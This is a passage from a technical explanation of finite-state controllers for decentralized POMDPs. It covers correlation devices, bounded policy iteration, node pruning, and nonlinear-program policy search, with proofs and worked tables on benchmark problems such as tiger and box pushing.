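The last row of the table is not in the article, but it follows from the definition of the device. If the device alternates between states 1 and 2 with certainty, and both agents choose A in state 1 and B in state 2, one node per agent is enough for a value of 100. The device serves here as shared memory that can keep track of time but cannot record what the agents have observed.

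### Replacing the device with extra nodes

Bernstein and colleagues proved that a team can do without the device if its controllers are large enough. For any joint controller with a device and any given start, some finite joint controller without one has at least as high a value from that start.

The proof relies on the fact that an average cannot exceed every number that goes into it. With the agents' controllers fixed, let Vₓ be the team's value if the device produces the infinite sequence of states x. The value E of the joint controller is the average of Vₓ over all sequences, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one sequence has a value of at least E. If the agents could follow such a sequence, they would not need the device.

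A finite controller cannot store an arbitrary infinite sequence, only one that eventually repeats. The next step therefore uses discounting. If two sequences have the same first k signals, the team's expected rewards are the same for the first k steps. After that, they can differ by at most 2Rmax per step, so

|Vₓ − Vₓ′| ≤ 2γᵏRmax/(1 − γ)

The article gives this bound without the factor 2, but the argument holds either way. Keeping the first k signals of any sequence and continuing with a repeating pattern changes the value by an arbitrarily small amount if k is large enough.

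Let M be the least upper bound of the values Vₓ. If E is less than M, some sequence has a value above E. A repeating sequence that agrees with it for long enough has a value of at least E.

The remaining possibility is that E equals M. A device with finitely many states can go round some cycle of states, so it can produce at least one repeating sequence. If this sequence had a value below M, then for a large enough k, every sequence with the same first k signals would also have a value below M. The device produces those k signals with positive probability, so the average E would be below M, which contradicts the assumption. The repeating sequence must therefore have the value E.

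Each agent can now store the chosen sequence in its own controller. If the sequence has L positions before it returns to an earlier one, the planner makes L copies of every node, one for each position. In a copy for position j, the agent uses the probabilities it would have used on seeing the jth signal. It then moves to a copy for the next position, whatever it observes. All agents advance one position per step, so they stay coordinated. They may still make independent random choices, because the construction removes only the shared randomness.

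In the two-state problem, repeating the sequence "heads, tails" forever has a value of 100, compared with an average of 0 for the shared coin. The sequence has two positions, so each agent's single node becomes two, which gives the alternating controller.

The theorem applies to one starting state at a time, so the sequence may depend on that state. A sequence that does better than the device from one starting state may do worse from another.

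The proof also gives no bound on the number of extra nodes in terms of the sizes of the controllers and the device alone. Its bound depends on the gap between M and E, which can be arbitrarily small. With Rmax = 10, γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, 51 positions are always enough, which would turn three nodes into 153. With a gap of 0.01, the same calculation gives about 95 positions. Bernstein and colleagues leave the number of nodes needed as an open problem. The proof also doesn't include a practical method for finding a good sequence.

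### What a device costs

A controller with |Q| nodes has |Q|·|A| action probabilities and |Q|²·|A|·|Ω| transition probabilities. A device with |C| states multiplies both numbers by |C| and adds |C|² probabilities of its own. The number of transition probabilities therefore grows linearly with the number of device states but with the square of the number of nodes. Doubling the device states doubles the number of value equations, while doubling every agent's nodes multiplies it by four for two agents and by 32 for five.

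For two agents in the box-pushing problem, the counts are:

| Nodes per agent | Device states | Probabilities to choose | Value equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 384 | 900 |
| 4 | 1 | 672 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 2 | 772 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,040 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,488 | 3,600 |

A two-state device requires fewer resources than doubling the number of nodes, but it still requires some. Comparing controllers with the same number of nodes, with and without a device, therefore favours the device. In this problem, a fairer comparison would set controllers with three nodes and a two-state device against controllers with four or five nodes and no device.

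Solving times also show both sides of the trade-off. Amato and colleagues optimized all the probabilities at once with a nonlinear solver, and measured mean times for the broadcast channel problem over ten random starting controllers:

| Nodes per agent | Without a device | With a two-state device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 3 s | 8 s |
| 3 | 764 s | 2,119 s |
| 4 | 4,061 s | 10,149 s |

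These times are estimates, because the solver ran on external machines whose load varied. The device made the search take two to three times as long, while adding a third node made it take about 250 times as long. One-node controllers already reached a value of 9.1 on this problem, and neither more nodes nor a device raised it. But in the two-agent tiger problem, the device led to much higher values for the same solving time. Amato and colleagues left it to future work to determine when a device is worth using.

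Whether a device helps depends partly on what the agents need to remember. An agent in the tiger problem must remember the sounds it has heard, and only its own nodes can do that. A device is most likely to help when memory is too short for a good deterministic policy and the reward depends on the agents' actions matching. By the theorem, larger controllers can replace the device, but a solver then has to find good values for many more probabilities.

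### When agents cannot rely on a shared signal

A team's designer can install the same seed in every agent, and the Dec-POMDP model assumes that all agents act in step. If either condition fails, the loss can be large. In the two-state problem, two agents whose generators have different seeds randomize independently, and their value drops from 0 to −50. If two agents follow an alternating device and one is a step behind, they always choose different actions, and their value drops from 100 to −100. Two-node controllers that alternate without a device fail in the same way.

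Agents that are not on a team may have no common designer to supply the seed. Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, extended the controller method to agents that may have different rewards and initial beliefs. Their method does not use a shared source of randomness, which they argue "may not be feasible in non-cooperative settings". Instead, each agent predicts what the others will do by modelling them as controllers, and it includes the nodes of those controllers in the hidden state of its own planning problem.

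Even if self-interested agents do share a signal, they may not act on it. Forges and Ray state the condition for a mediator who draws a combination of actions with probability p and privately recommends to each player its part. For every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sums run over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. The condition means that following the recommendation gives player i at least as high a payoff as any other action, provided the others follow theirs. Aumann's device meets this condition, but the mediator in a game by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial does not. That mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability, with payoffs (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), so both players would get 4 on average if they obeyed. But when the mediator picks (2, 7),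 player 1 can raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by choosing another row. The only correlated equilibrium of this game gives each player 3.

Commitment can solve this problem. If each player must accept or reject the device before the draw, and acceptance is binding, accepting gives 4. A player who rejects it while the other accepts can expect at most 2.67. A team's designer has this kind of commitment from the start, because the agents run the controllers they receive.

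People do not reliably follow such recommendations either. Forges and Ray report a 2010 experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with the game of Chicken, in which each player gains by standing firm only if the other gives way. Participants followed about 75 per cent of the recommendations from devices that met the condition and 53 per cent from devices that did not.

An opponent could exploit a team whose signals it can predict, so the team would have to keep the seed secret, and replacing random signals with a short repeating sequence would be risky. This problem does not arise for the theorem on removing the device, because the environment in a Dec-POMDP has fixed probabilities and does not adapt to the team's plan.

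Game theorists have studied similar devices for stochastic games, in which players see the state and each other's past actions but have their own payoffs. Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, defines an autonomous correlation device as one whose signals may depend on its earlier signals but not on the play of the game. The device of Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein is an autonomous device that sends all agents the same signal. Solan and Vieille, in *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, distinguish autonomous devices from stationary ones, which draw signals from the same distribution at every stage, as a repeated coin toss does. They prove that every stochastic game has an equilibrium payoff that players can reach with an autonomous device, but prove the same for stationary devices only in a narrower class of games.

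Players without a trusted device can sometimes exchange messages instead. Solan shows that private messages at every stage are enough if there are at least four players and each has finitely many actions. The members of a Dec-POMDP team cannot exchange messages while acting, so they have to agree on their random numbers before they start.

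## Improving controllers with linear programs, 2003 to 2009

A planner can compute the value of a joint controller by solving linear equations. Choosing the controller's probabilities is much harder, because the value equations multiply them by one another and by values that also depend on them. The task becomes easy if the planner changes one node at a time and holds the rest of the controller and its current values fixed. The problem is then a linear program, in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. Standard software can find the global optimum of such a program.

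Bernstein and colleagues trace the idea to Platzman's work in 1980. Poupart and Boutilier made it efficient for a single agent in *Bounded Finite State Controllers* (2003), and called their method bounded policy iteration. They wanted to combine the strengths of two earlier methods. Hansen's policy iteration converges to an optimal policy, but its controllers often grow too large to handle. Gradient ascent keeps the size fixed but can settle on a simple policy that is far from optimal. Their example is a system that asks users questions to learn their preferences. If every question carries a penalty and only a series of answers is informative, gradient ascent may settle on asking nothing.

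### A bounded backup for one agent

To improve a node q, the planner looks for new probabilities that the agent would use for one step, on the assumption that it follows the old controller from the second step on. Let x(a) be the new probability of action a, and let x(a, o, q′) be the probability of choosing a and then, if the observation is o, moving to node q′. The linear program maximizes Δ subject to

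V(q, s) + Δ ≤ Σ x(a) R(s, a) + γ Σ x(a, o, q′) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) V(q′, s′), for every state s

Σ x(a) = 1

Σ x(a, o, q′) = x(a), for every action a and observation o

with no x below zero. In the first line, the sums run over actions, observations, next nodes and next states. In the last line, the sum runs over next nodes. The values V come from evaluating the old controller, so they are constants here. The variable x(a, o, q′) stands for the product P(a | q) P(q′ | q, a, o), and treating this product as a single unknown keeps the program linear. The planner later divides it by x(a) to recover the transition probability.

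The old probabilities satisfy all the constraints with Δ = 0, so the program always has a solution. If the best Δ is positive, the new probabilities are better from every state by at least that amount, and the planner adopts them in a step called a bounded backup.

Poupart and Boutilier first wrote the program with one variable for every combination of an action and a choice of next node for each observation. They then noticed that many of these variables could be added together. For an agent with four actions, five observations and ten nodes, this cuts their number from about 400,000 to 205.

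The agent will use the new probabilities every time it is in node q, and this cannot lower the value, even though the program compares only a single new step with the old controller. Using the new probabilities at the first step and the old controller afterwards is at least as good as using the old controller throughout, from every node and state. The same comparison applies at the second step, wherever the agent then is, so using the new probabilities for two steps is at least as good as using them for one. Repeating the argument gives a sequence of values that never decreases and, because of discounting, converges to the value of using the new probabilities forever.

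### Where the backups stop

The two-state problem of Singh and colleagues shows how this caution can stop the search early. Suppose the controller has one node and always chooses A₁. With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, its value is −80 from state 1 and −100 from state 2. If the agent chose A₂ once and then went back to always choosing A₁, it would get 10 + 0.9 × (−80) = −62 from state 2, a gain of 38. From state 1 it would get −10 + 0.9 × (−80) = −82, a loss of 2. Any positive probability of A₂ therefore violates the constraint for state 1 unless Δ is negative, so the bounded backup leaves the controller unchanged.

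But choosing A₂ with probability 0.1 at every step would raise the values of the two states to −49.6 and −65.6. Starting in state 1, the agent loses a little at first but gains much more later, when A₂ gets it out of state 2. The linear program misses this gain because it uses the old values from the second step on.

Poupart and Boutilier describe all such stopping points geometrically. A node's value at belief b is Σ b(s) V(q, s), which is a straight line when there are two states. The backed-up value function lies on or above these lines. It gives the highest value the agent could get at each belief from one newly chosen step followed by the old controller. A bounded backup can raise a node's line if the backed-up function is strictly above it at every belief. The search has reached a local optimum when every node's line touches the backed-up function somewhere. In the example, the line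 touches it at the belief that the state is certainly 1.

Wherever gradient ascent stops, the nodes that the agent can reach from its starting belief also touch the backed-up function. The example shows that the reverse is not true, so bounded policy iteration can get stuck in more places than gradient ascent. The planner can use the belief at the point of contact to escape, and linear-program software returns this belief without extra computation. The planner looks one step ahead from it. If the agent can reach a belief where a new choice would improve on the current value, the planner adds a node that makes that choice.

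In the example, A₁ leads from state 1 to state 2, where A₂ would be better. The planner adds a second node that chooses A₂ and returns to the first. The next bounded backup changes the first node so that it chooses A₁ and moves to the second. This produces the alternating controller, which has a value of 100 from state 1.

Poupart and Boutilier tested this combination on a preference problem like the one above and on a navigation problem. It consistently found the optimal policy on both, while gradient ascent stopped at a local optimum. On a larger problem, a game of tag, it matched the return of point-based value iteration, a method that plans only for a sample of beliefs reachable from a given start.

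### Bounded backups for a team

In 2005 Bernstein and colleagues extended the method to teams, in the same paper that introduced the correlation device. If agent 2's controller and the device are fixed, agent 1 faces a single-agent problem whose state consists of the environment's state s, agent 2's node q₂ and the device state c. Agent 1 sees only c, so the planner chooses separate probabilities for each c and treats the rest as hidden. To improve node q₁, it maximizes Δ subject to

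V(q₁, q₂, s, c) + Δ ≤ Σ P(a₂ | q₂, c) [ x(c, a₁) R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ x(c, a₁, o₁, q₁′) P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂, c) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) P(c′ | c) V(q₁′, q₂′, s′, c′) ]

for every state s, every node q₂ and every device state c. The outer sum runs over both agents' actions, and the inner sum over both observations, both next nodes, the next state and the next device state. As before, the x(c, a₁) must add up to 1 for each c, and the x(c, a₁, o₁, q₁′) must add up to x(c, a₁).

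The planner can improve the device in the same way. For a device state c, the unknowns are x(c′), the new probabilities of moving to each state c′, and the constraints are

V(q₁, q₂, s, c) + Δ ≤ Σ P(a₁ | q₁, c) P(a₂ | q₂, c) [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(q₁′ | q₁, a₁, o₁, c) P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂, c) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) x(c′) V(q₁′, q₂′, s′, c′) ]

for every s, q₁ and q₂, with Σ x(c′) = 1. The change affects only later steps, because the agents have already seen c when they act.

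The argument that value cannot fall also applies to both programs. They differ from the single-agent case mainly in size. In box pushing, with three nodes per agent and a two-state device, the program for one agent's node has 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 inequalities, and the program for a device state has 900. Each additional agent multiplies these counts by its number of nodes.

### Why the team version stalls

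Any one of these inequalities can block an improvement. The program rejects new probabilities that raise the value in 599 of the 600 cases and lower it in the last, even if that case never occurs. For example, two agents that both start in node 1 and alternate between two nodes in step are never in different nodes, but the program still requires that the value of every mismatched pair not fall. The number of inequalities grows with the size of the controllers.

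The program takes no account of where the team starts. Amato and colleagues describe how Pascal Poupart later reduced this problem for a single agent by weighting each pair of a node and a state. The weight w is the expected discounted number of visits to the pair:

w(q′, s′) = b₀(q′, s′) + γ Σ w(q, s) P(a | q) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) P(q′ | q, a, o)

Here b₀(q′, s′) is the probability of starting in the pair (q′, s′). The planner maximizes the weighted sum of the improvements and may allow a small loss at each pair.

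Allowing a loss removes the guarantee that value never falls, and the effect depends on the size of the loss allowed. In the two-state problem, starting from state 1, the agent that always chooses A₁ visits state 1 once, with a weight of 1, and then stays in state 2, with a weight of 9. If the planner allows a loss of 0.2, it gives A₂ a probability of 0.1, and the value from the start rises from −80 to −49.6. If it allows a loss of 2, it switches to A₂ entirely, and the value drops to −100.

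A team faces a further obstacle, because each backup changes only one agent or the device. Amato and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Policy Iteration for Infinite-Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, use a game with a single state and these rewards for the team:

| | Agent 2 chooses action 1 | Agent 2 chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses action 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses action 2 | −10 | 3 |

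If both agents have one node and always choose action 1, they earn 20 in total at γ = 0.9. They would earn 30 if both always chose action 2. But if only agent 1 switches, the reward for that step falls from 2 to −10, and if only agent 2 switches, it falls to 1. A bounded backup therefore cannot make either switch, and weighting states differently would not help because there is only one state.

### Adding and removing nodes

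Bernstein and colleagues' 2009 policy iteration algorithm avoids getting permanently stuck in local optima by letting the controllers grow. It generalizes Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein's 2004 method for finite horizons. Each iteration evaluates the joint controller, enlarges every agent's controller by an exhaustive backup that leaves the correlation device unchanged, and then shrinks or improves the result without losing value.

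An exhaustive backup gives agent i a new deterministic node for every combination of an action and a way of assigning a next node to each observation, for a total of |Aᵢ| · |Qᵢ|^|Ωᵢ| new nodes. In the tiger problem, an agent with one node gets 3 × 1² = 3 new ones, then 3 × 3² = 27, then 3 × 27² = 2,187. These counts leave out the old nodes, each of which has an exact duplicate among the new ones. They also equal the numbers of policy trees for one, two and three steps, because repeated exhaustive backups amount to listing all the trees.

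The planner therefore tries to remove nodes after each backup. It can remove node q₁ if agent 1 would do at least as well by picking one of its other nodes at random, with some fixed probabilities y:

V(q₁, q₂, s, c) ≤ Σ y(r) V(r, q₂, s, c), for every s, q₂ and c

The sum is over agent 1's other nodes r. Another linear program finds suitable probabilities if they exist. The planner then redirects every transition into q₁ to the other nodes, with probabilities y. It can use the same test to remove states of the correlation device.

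Hansen's original algorithm removed a node only if some other single node was at least as good in every state. With random transitions, a mixture of other nodes can also replace a node. Suppose three nodes of a single agent have values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two states. Neither of the first two is better than the third in both states, but a fair coin flip between them is worth (5, 5), so the third can be removed. Poupart and Boutilier proved that a mixture at least as good as a node in every state exists exactly when, at every belief, at least one of the other nodes is as good as that node.

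Bernstein and colleagues call any change of this kind a value-preserving transformation. A joint controller D preserves the value of C if the planner can map each agent's nodes in C, and each device state, to a probability distribution over the corresponding nodes in D so that the expected value is at least as high from every state and every combination of nodes. Removing dominated nodes meets this condition, and so do bounded backups.

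### When to stop

The algorithm stops after iteration t if γᵗ⁺¹Rmax/(1 − γ), which bounds the total reward after step t, is at most ε. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the joint controller is then within ε of the optimum from every starting state. After t exhaustive backups with no other changes, the controllers contain every deterministic plan for t steps, so the best combination of start nodes is optimal for those steps, and the bound limits the loss from later ones. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, however, the best and worst continuations can differ by twice the bound, so guaranteeing ε takes about seven more iterations at γ = 0.9.

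The proof must also show that changing the controllers between backups does not lower the resulting value. By a lemma, if D preserves the value of C, it still does so after an exhaustive backup of both. Each new node in C consists of an action and a next node for each observation. D gains new nodes with the same action that lead to the replacements for those next nodes. If the replacements are random, a random choice among D's new nodes has the same effect. By induction, t iterations of the full algorithm give at least the value of t exhaustive backups alone.

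The single-agent algorithm has a more informative stopping test, which bounds the distance from the optimum by comparing the value functions of successive iterations. No such test was available for teams, so the team algorithm counts iterations instead. In the grid meeting problem, Bernstein and colleagues' computer ran out of resources after two iterations, when the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 7.29. This guarantee is uninformative because the upper bound on the team's value is 7.129.

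Single-agent algorithms can also discard many nodes before generating them all. For a team, whether a node is useful depends on nodes that the other agents may not have yet. The planner can still discard nodes early for the last agent, once every other agent has completed its exhaustive backup, but Bernstein and colleagues found no general method for doing so across the team.

### The 2009 experiments

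Bernstein and colleagues first started each agent with a single node that repeated the first action in the problem's description: opening the left door, moving up or turning left. There was no device. In each iteration they performed an exhaustive backup and then alternated between the agents, removing nodes until neither controller could shrink further. In a second version they also applied bounded backups to every node until nothing improved. The table gives the value from the start, with the number of nodes per agent in brackets:

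| Problem | Iteration | Nodes per agent without removal | Removal only | Removal and bounded backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0 | 1 | −150 (1) | −150 (1) |
| | 1 | 3 | −137 (3) | −20 (3) |
| | 2 | 27 | −117.8 (15) | −20 (15) |
| | 3 | 2,187 | −98.9 (255) | −20* (255) |
| Meeting in a grid | 0 | 1 | 2.8 (1) | 2.8 (1) |
| | 1 | 5 | 3.4 (5) | 3.8 (5) |
| | 2 | 3,125 | 3.7 (80) | 4.78* (125) |
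| Box pushing | 0 | 1 | −2 (1) | −2 (1) |
| | 1 | 4 | −2 (2) | 6.3 (2) |
| | 2 | 4,096 | 12.8 (9) | 42.7* (16 and 17) |

An asterisk marks iterations in which the bounded backups exhausted the computer's time or memory before they were finished.

Removing nodes saves a great deal of memory, but the controllers still become too large to evaluate after a few backups. A fourth backup in the tiger problem would turn 255 nodes into 3 × 255² = 195,075 per agent, and evaluating that joint controller would require solving about 76 billion equations.

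The values in the "removal only" column rise slowly because each exhaustive backup improves just one more step. After the first tiger iteration, the agents listen once, for a reward of −2, and then go back to opening the left door forever, which gives −2 + 0.9 × (−150) = −137. Bounded backups can change what the agents do at every later step, and one iteration with them is enough to reach −20. The team can get that value just by listening forever, and two more iterations did not improve on it.

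For the second set of experiments, Bernstein and colleagues dropped the exhaustive backups and fixed the sizes of the controllers. Each run began with random deterministic controllers and a device of one or two states. Each step applied a bounded backup to a randomly chosen node of an agent or the device. A run lasted 200 steps, although values often settled sooner. The researchers made 20 runs for each combination of sizes, recorded the best value, and increased the sizes until a run could not finish within four hours.

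On all three problems, the best of these runs beat the exhaustive backups, even though bounded backups alone are not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Adding a second device state raised the best value in most cases. The results varied considerably from run to run, so the starting controller mattered, and the best of 20 runs partly reflects luck. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they did not try other starting controllers or other orders of choosing nodes.

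Adding nodes helped at first, but the largest controllers sometimes did worse than smaller ones. This decline was clearest in the tiger problem and visible to some extent in the grid problem. In box pushing, memory ran out before any decline appeared. A large controller can always match a smaller one by leaving its extra nodes unused, so the decline must come from the search. Bernstein and colleagues attribute it to the constraints. They argue that with more nodes, a change has to avoid harm in more combinations, so the search gets stuck sooner.

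They suggest relaxing the constraints so that each transformation may lower values by a small amount. If each transformation may lower values by up to 0.1, the algorithm still converges to within 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) of the optimum, which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9. They had not yet tested whether this helps the search escape local optima.

### Pruning at sampled beliefs

Amato and Zilberstein's one-state game also shows why removing nodes for one agent at a time leaves useless ones behind. Suppose both agents already follow the optimal policy of always choosing action 2. An exhaustive backup then gives each agent a new node that chooses action 1 once and action 2 from then on. The team earns 29 if both agents start in this new node, 28 if only agent 1 does, 17 if only agent 2 does, and 30 if neither does. An agent whose partner starts in the new node therefore does best to start there too, so the test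 keeps the node for both agents even though the team earns most when neither uses it. Bernstein and colleagues compare such nodes to incredible threats in game theory, which matter only if someone acts against their own interest.

Heuristic policy iteration removes nodes for all agents together and focuses on situations that can follow from the given start. The planner samples beliefs about the environment's state by simulating actions and observations from the start, using an assumed policy for the other agents. In the 2009 experiments on the tiger problem, the assumed policy was to listen with probability 0.8 and open each door with probability 0.1. After each exhaustive backup, the planner finds the combination of nodes with the highest value at each sampled belief and keeps only the nodes in these combinations. In the one-state game, this leaves only the optimal controllers.

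It then applies the linear test for removing a node, but only at the sampled beliefs. If B is the set of these beliefs, the test without a device is

Σ b(s) [ Σ y(r) V(r, q₂, s) − V(q₁, q₂, s) ] ≥ 0, for every b in B and every q₂

The outer sum runs over states, and the inner one over agent 1's other nodes r. Using a few beliefs instead of all the states makes the test easier to pass, so more nodes are removed, but convergence to the optimum is no longer guaranteed. An agent acting alone could not compute the sampled beliefs, and a node that looks useless at all of them might be needed at a belief that was not sampled.

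In Amato and Zilberstein's experiments, the smaller controllers allowed more iterations. On the tiger problem, the heuristic completed 15 iterations and reached a value of −43.3 with controllers of 18 and 21 nodes. The exact algorithm without bounded backups reached −98.9 with 255 nodes per agent after three iterations. The heuristic's result was still worse than always listening. On box pushing, the heuristic reached 35.6 with four nodes per agent, compared with 12.8 with nine. The gain on the grid problem was small, from 3.7 to 4.1, and took about 15 hours of computing. Adding a nonlinear program to each iteration gave the best results on all three problems.

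*Point-Based Bounded Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs* (Kim and Kim, 2010) returned to controllers of fixed size. Its algorithm determines which nodes the agents can reach and uses different criteria to improve reachable and unreachable nodes. A node that no agent can reach from the start does not affect the team's value, so the node's own value may fall, which the original linear program does not allow. On benchmark problems, the algorithm was competitive with nonlinear programming in both solution time and policy quality.

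## Policy search as a nonlinear program, 2006 to 2010

A bounded backup evaluates a change using the controller's old values, so it can miss improvements. From 2006 on, Christopher Amato, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein avoided this by solving for all the probabilities and values at once. Their planner maximizes the value from the start, subject to the value equations, which tie the values to the probabilities.

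This removes two obstacles that stall bounded backups. The planner can change every node of every agent in a single step, so it can find improvements that require two agents to change together. It can also let the value fall for combinations of nodes and states that never occur, because it maximizes only the value from the start. But the planner must solve a nonlinear program (NLP), because the value equations now multiply unknowns by one another.

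Amato and colleagues presented the nonlinear program for a single agent in January 2006. A workshop paper from the same year, *Optimal Fixed-Size Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, extended it to teams. A journal article, published online in 2009 and in print in 2010, changed the form of the team program.

### The program for one agent

For a single agent, let z(q, s) be the value of starting in node q and state s, and let x(q, a, o, q′) stand for the product P(a | q) P(q′ | q, a, o). The planner maximizes

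Σ b₀(s) z(q⁰, s)

subject to

z(q, s) = Σ x(q, a, o*, q′) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) x(q, a, o, q′) z(q′, s′), for every q and s

Σ x(q, a, o, q′) = 1, for every q and o

Σ x(q, a, o, q′) = Σ x(q, a, o*, q′), for every q, a and o

with no x below zero. In the first line, the first sum runs over actions and next nodes, and the second also over observations and next states. The sum in the second line runs over actions and next nodes, and the sums in the last line over next nodes only.

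The symbol o* is an arbitrary observation that the planner fixes in advance. Summing x(q, a, o, q′) over the next nodes q′ gives P(a | q), the probability of taking action a at node q. This probability must be the same for every o, because the agent acts before it observes. The last constraint enforces this by requiring the sum for each observation to equal the sum for o*.

The merged variable x comes from the bounded backup, where it made the program linear. Here z is also unknown, so the program contains products of x and z. No term multiplies more than two unknowns, whereas separate variables for actions and transitions would produce some terms with three. Amato and colleagues call this formulation a quadratically constrained linear program because its objective is linear and its constraints are at most quadratic.

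### The program for a team

In Amato and colleagues' 2010 article, each agent i has its own action variables xᵢ(qᵢ, aᵢ) and transition variables yᵢ(qᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ, qᵢ′). The values z(q₁, q₂, s) belong to the team. For two agents, the planner maximizes

Σ b₀(s) z(q₁⁰, q₂⁰, s)

subject to

z(q₁, q₂, s) = Σ x₁(q₁, a₁) x₂(q₂, a₂) [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) y₁(q₁, a₁, o₁, q₁′) y₂(q₂, a₂, o₂, q₂′) z(q₁′, q₂′, s′) ]

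for every q₁, q₂ and s. For each agent, the x's must also add up to 1 at every node, and the y's must add up to 1 for every node, action and observation. No x or y may be negative. The long constraint is the value equation of a joint controller, with unknowns in place of the known probabilities.

A correlation device adds the variables w(c, c′), the probabilities of moving from device state c to c′. Every other variable also depends on c, and the value equation becomes

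z(q₁, q₂, s, c) = Σ x₁(q₁, a₁, c) x₂(q₂, a₂, c) [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) y₁(q₁, a₁, o₁, q₁′, c) y₂(q₂, a₂, o₂, q₂′, c) w(c, c′) z(q₁′, q₂′, s′, c′) ]

The objective is the value from the start nodes and a chosen start state of the device. The w's must sum to 1 for each c.

For the tiger problem with three nodes per agent, the planner has to choose this many variables:

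| Variables | Without a device | With a two-state device |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 18 | 36 |
| Transition probabilities | 108 | 216 |
| Device probabilities | – | 4 |
| Values | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 144 | 292 |

Without a device, only 84 of these variables can vary freely, because the 18 value equations determine the values and 42 further equations make the probabilities add up to 1. With the device, 170 can vary freely.

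The degree of the program is the largest number of unknowns multiplied in any term. In the value equation for n agents, a term can contain n action probabilities, n transition probabilities and one value, so the degree is 2n + 1. The device adds one more factor. The degree is therefore 5 for two agents and 11 for five, or 6 and 12 with a device.

The 2010 article merges action and transition probabilities only for a single agent. Merging them for each agent in the multi-agent program would lower its degree to n + 1. For the tiger problem, this would give a program of degree 3 with 126 variables.

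### A global solution is a fixed-size optimum

Amato and colleagues prove that a global solution of the team program gives the best joint controller of the chosen size from the given start. They show that the program's feasible points, the choices of variables that satisfy all the constraints, correspond exactly to joint controllers and their values.

The probabilities and values of any joint controller with the right numbers of nodes form a feasible point, because the probabilities satisfy the probability constraints and the values satisfy the value equations. The objective at this point is the controller's value from the start.

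At any feasible point, the x's and y's are valid probabilities for each agent separately, so they define a joint controller. With these probabilities fixed, the value equations are linear in z and have exactly one solution, because the matrix I − γT always has an inverse. The z's must therefore be the true values of that controller. Higher values would violate the equations, so a solver cannot use them to raise the objective.

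The maximum objective is therefore the highest value of any joint controller of this size. Some controller achieves it, because the valid probabilities form a closed and bounded set and the value changes continuously with them.

Fixing the start nodes in advance does not lower the best achievable value, since the planner can number the nodes as it likes. Choosing them at random would not raise it, because the average over start nodes cannot exceed the value of the best ones. The same proof covers the program with a correlation device.

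The theorem applies only to a global solution, and a solver may stop at a local one.

### One node per agent, worked in full

The two-agent, two-state problem in Bernstein and colleagues' 2009 article is small enough to solve by hand. With R = 10, the team earns 10 and the state changes if both agents choose A in state 1 or both choose B in state 2. Otherwise, the team loses 10 and the state stays the same.

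With one node, an agent always returns to the node it was in, so every transition variable equals 1. Only the probabilities p₁ and p₂ with which the two agents choose A remain. Let u = p₁p₂ be the probability that both choose A, and v = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) the probability that both choose B. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the program is to maximize z(1) subject to

z(1) = u [10 + 0.9 z(2)] + (1 − u) [−10 + 0.9 z(1)]

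z(2) = v [10 + 0.9 z(1)] + (1 − v) [−10 + 0.9 z(2)]

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

z(1) − z(2) = 20(u − v) / (0.1 + 0.9(u + v))

and substituting this into the first equation gives

z(1) = −100 + 200u(1 + 18v) / (1 + 9u + 9v)

For any given u, this value rises with v. Since v = 1 − (p₁ + p₂) + u, it is largest when the sum p₁ + p₂ is smallest, and two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best agents therefore use the same probability p, and the search has only one dimension:

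| Probability of A for each agent | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −80 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.54 | −49.3 | −52.2 |
| 0.9 | −77.2 | −96.3 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |

The fixed-size optimum from state 1 is −49.3, at p ≈ 0.54. Choosing A slightly more often than B helps because the team knows that A is the right action at the first step. This lowers the value from state 2. The program allows that decrease, but a bounded backup would not.

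Always choosing A is a local optimum, although its value is only −80. If only one agent sometimes chooses B, the two never choose B together, and the value falls. If both choose B with probability 0.01, they choose it together only once in 10,000 steps, and the value is −80.006. The team gains only when each agent chooses B with a probability above about 0.012. A solver that starts at "always A" and takes only small uphill steps will stay there.

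Adding either a two-state device or a second node for each agent raises the optimum to 100, because the team can then alternate. No joint controller can do better, because the reward is at most 10 per step. The full program has 10 variables with one node per agent, 24 with the device added, and 32 with two nodes per agent and no device.

### Why the program is not convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the feasible set is convex and the objective is linear, every local optimum is a global optimum, and solvers can reliably find one. The worked example does not meet this condition.

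The values from the two states are −80 and −100 if both agents always choose A, and −100 and −80 if both always choose B. Halfway between these two feasible points, each agent chooses A with probability 0.5 and both values are −90. But the true values of that controller are both −50, so the halfway point violates the value equations.

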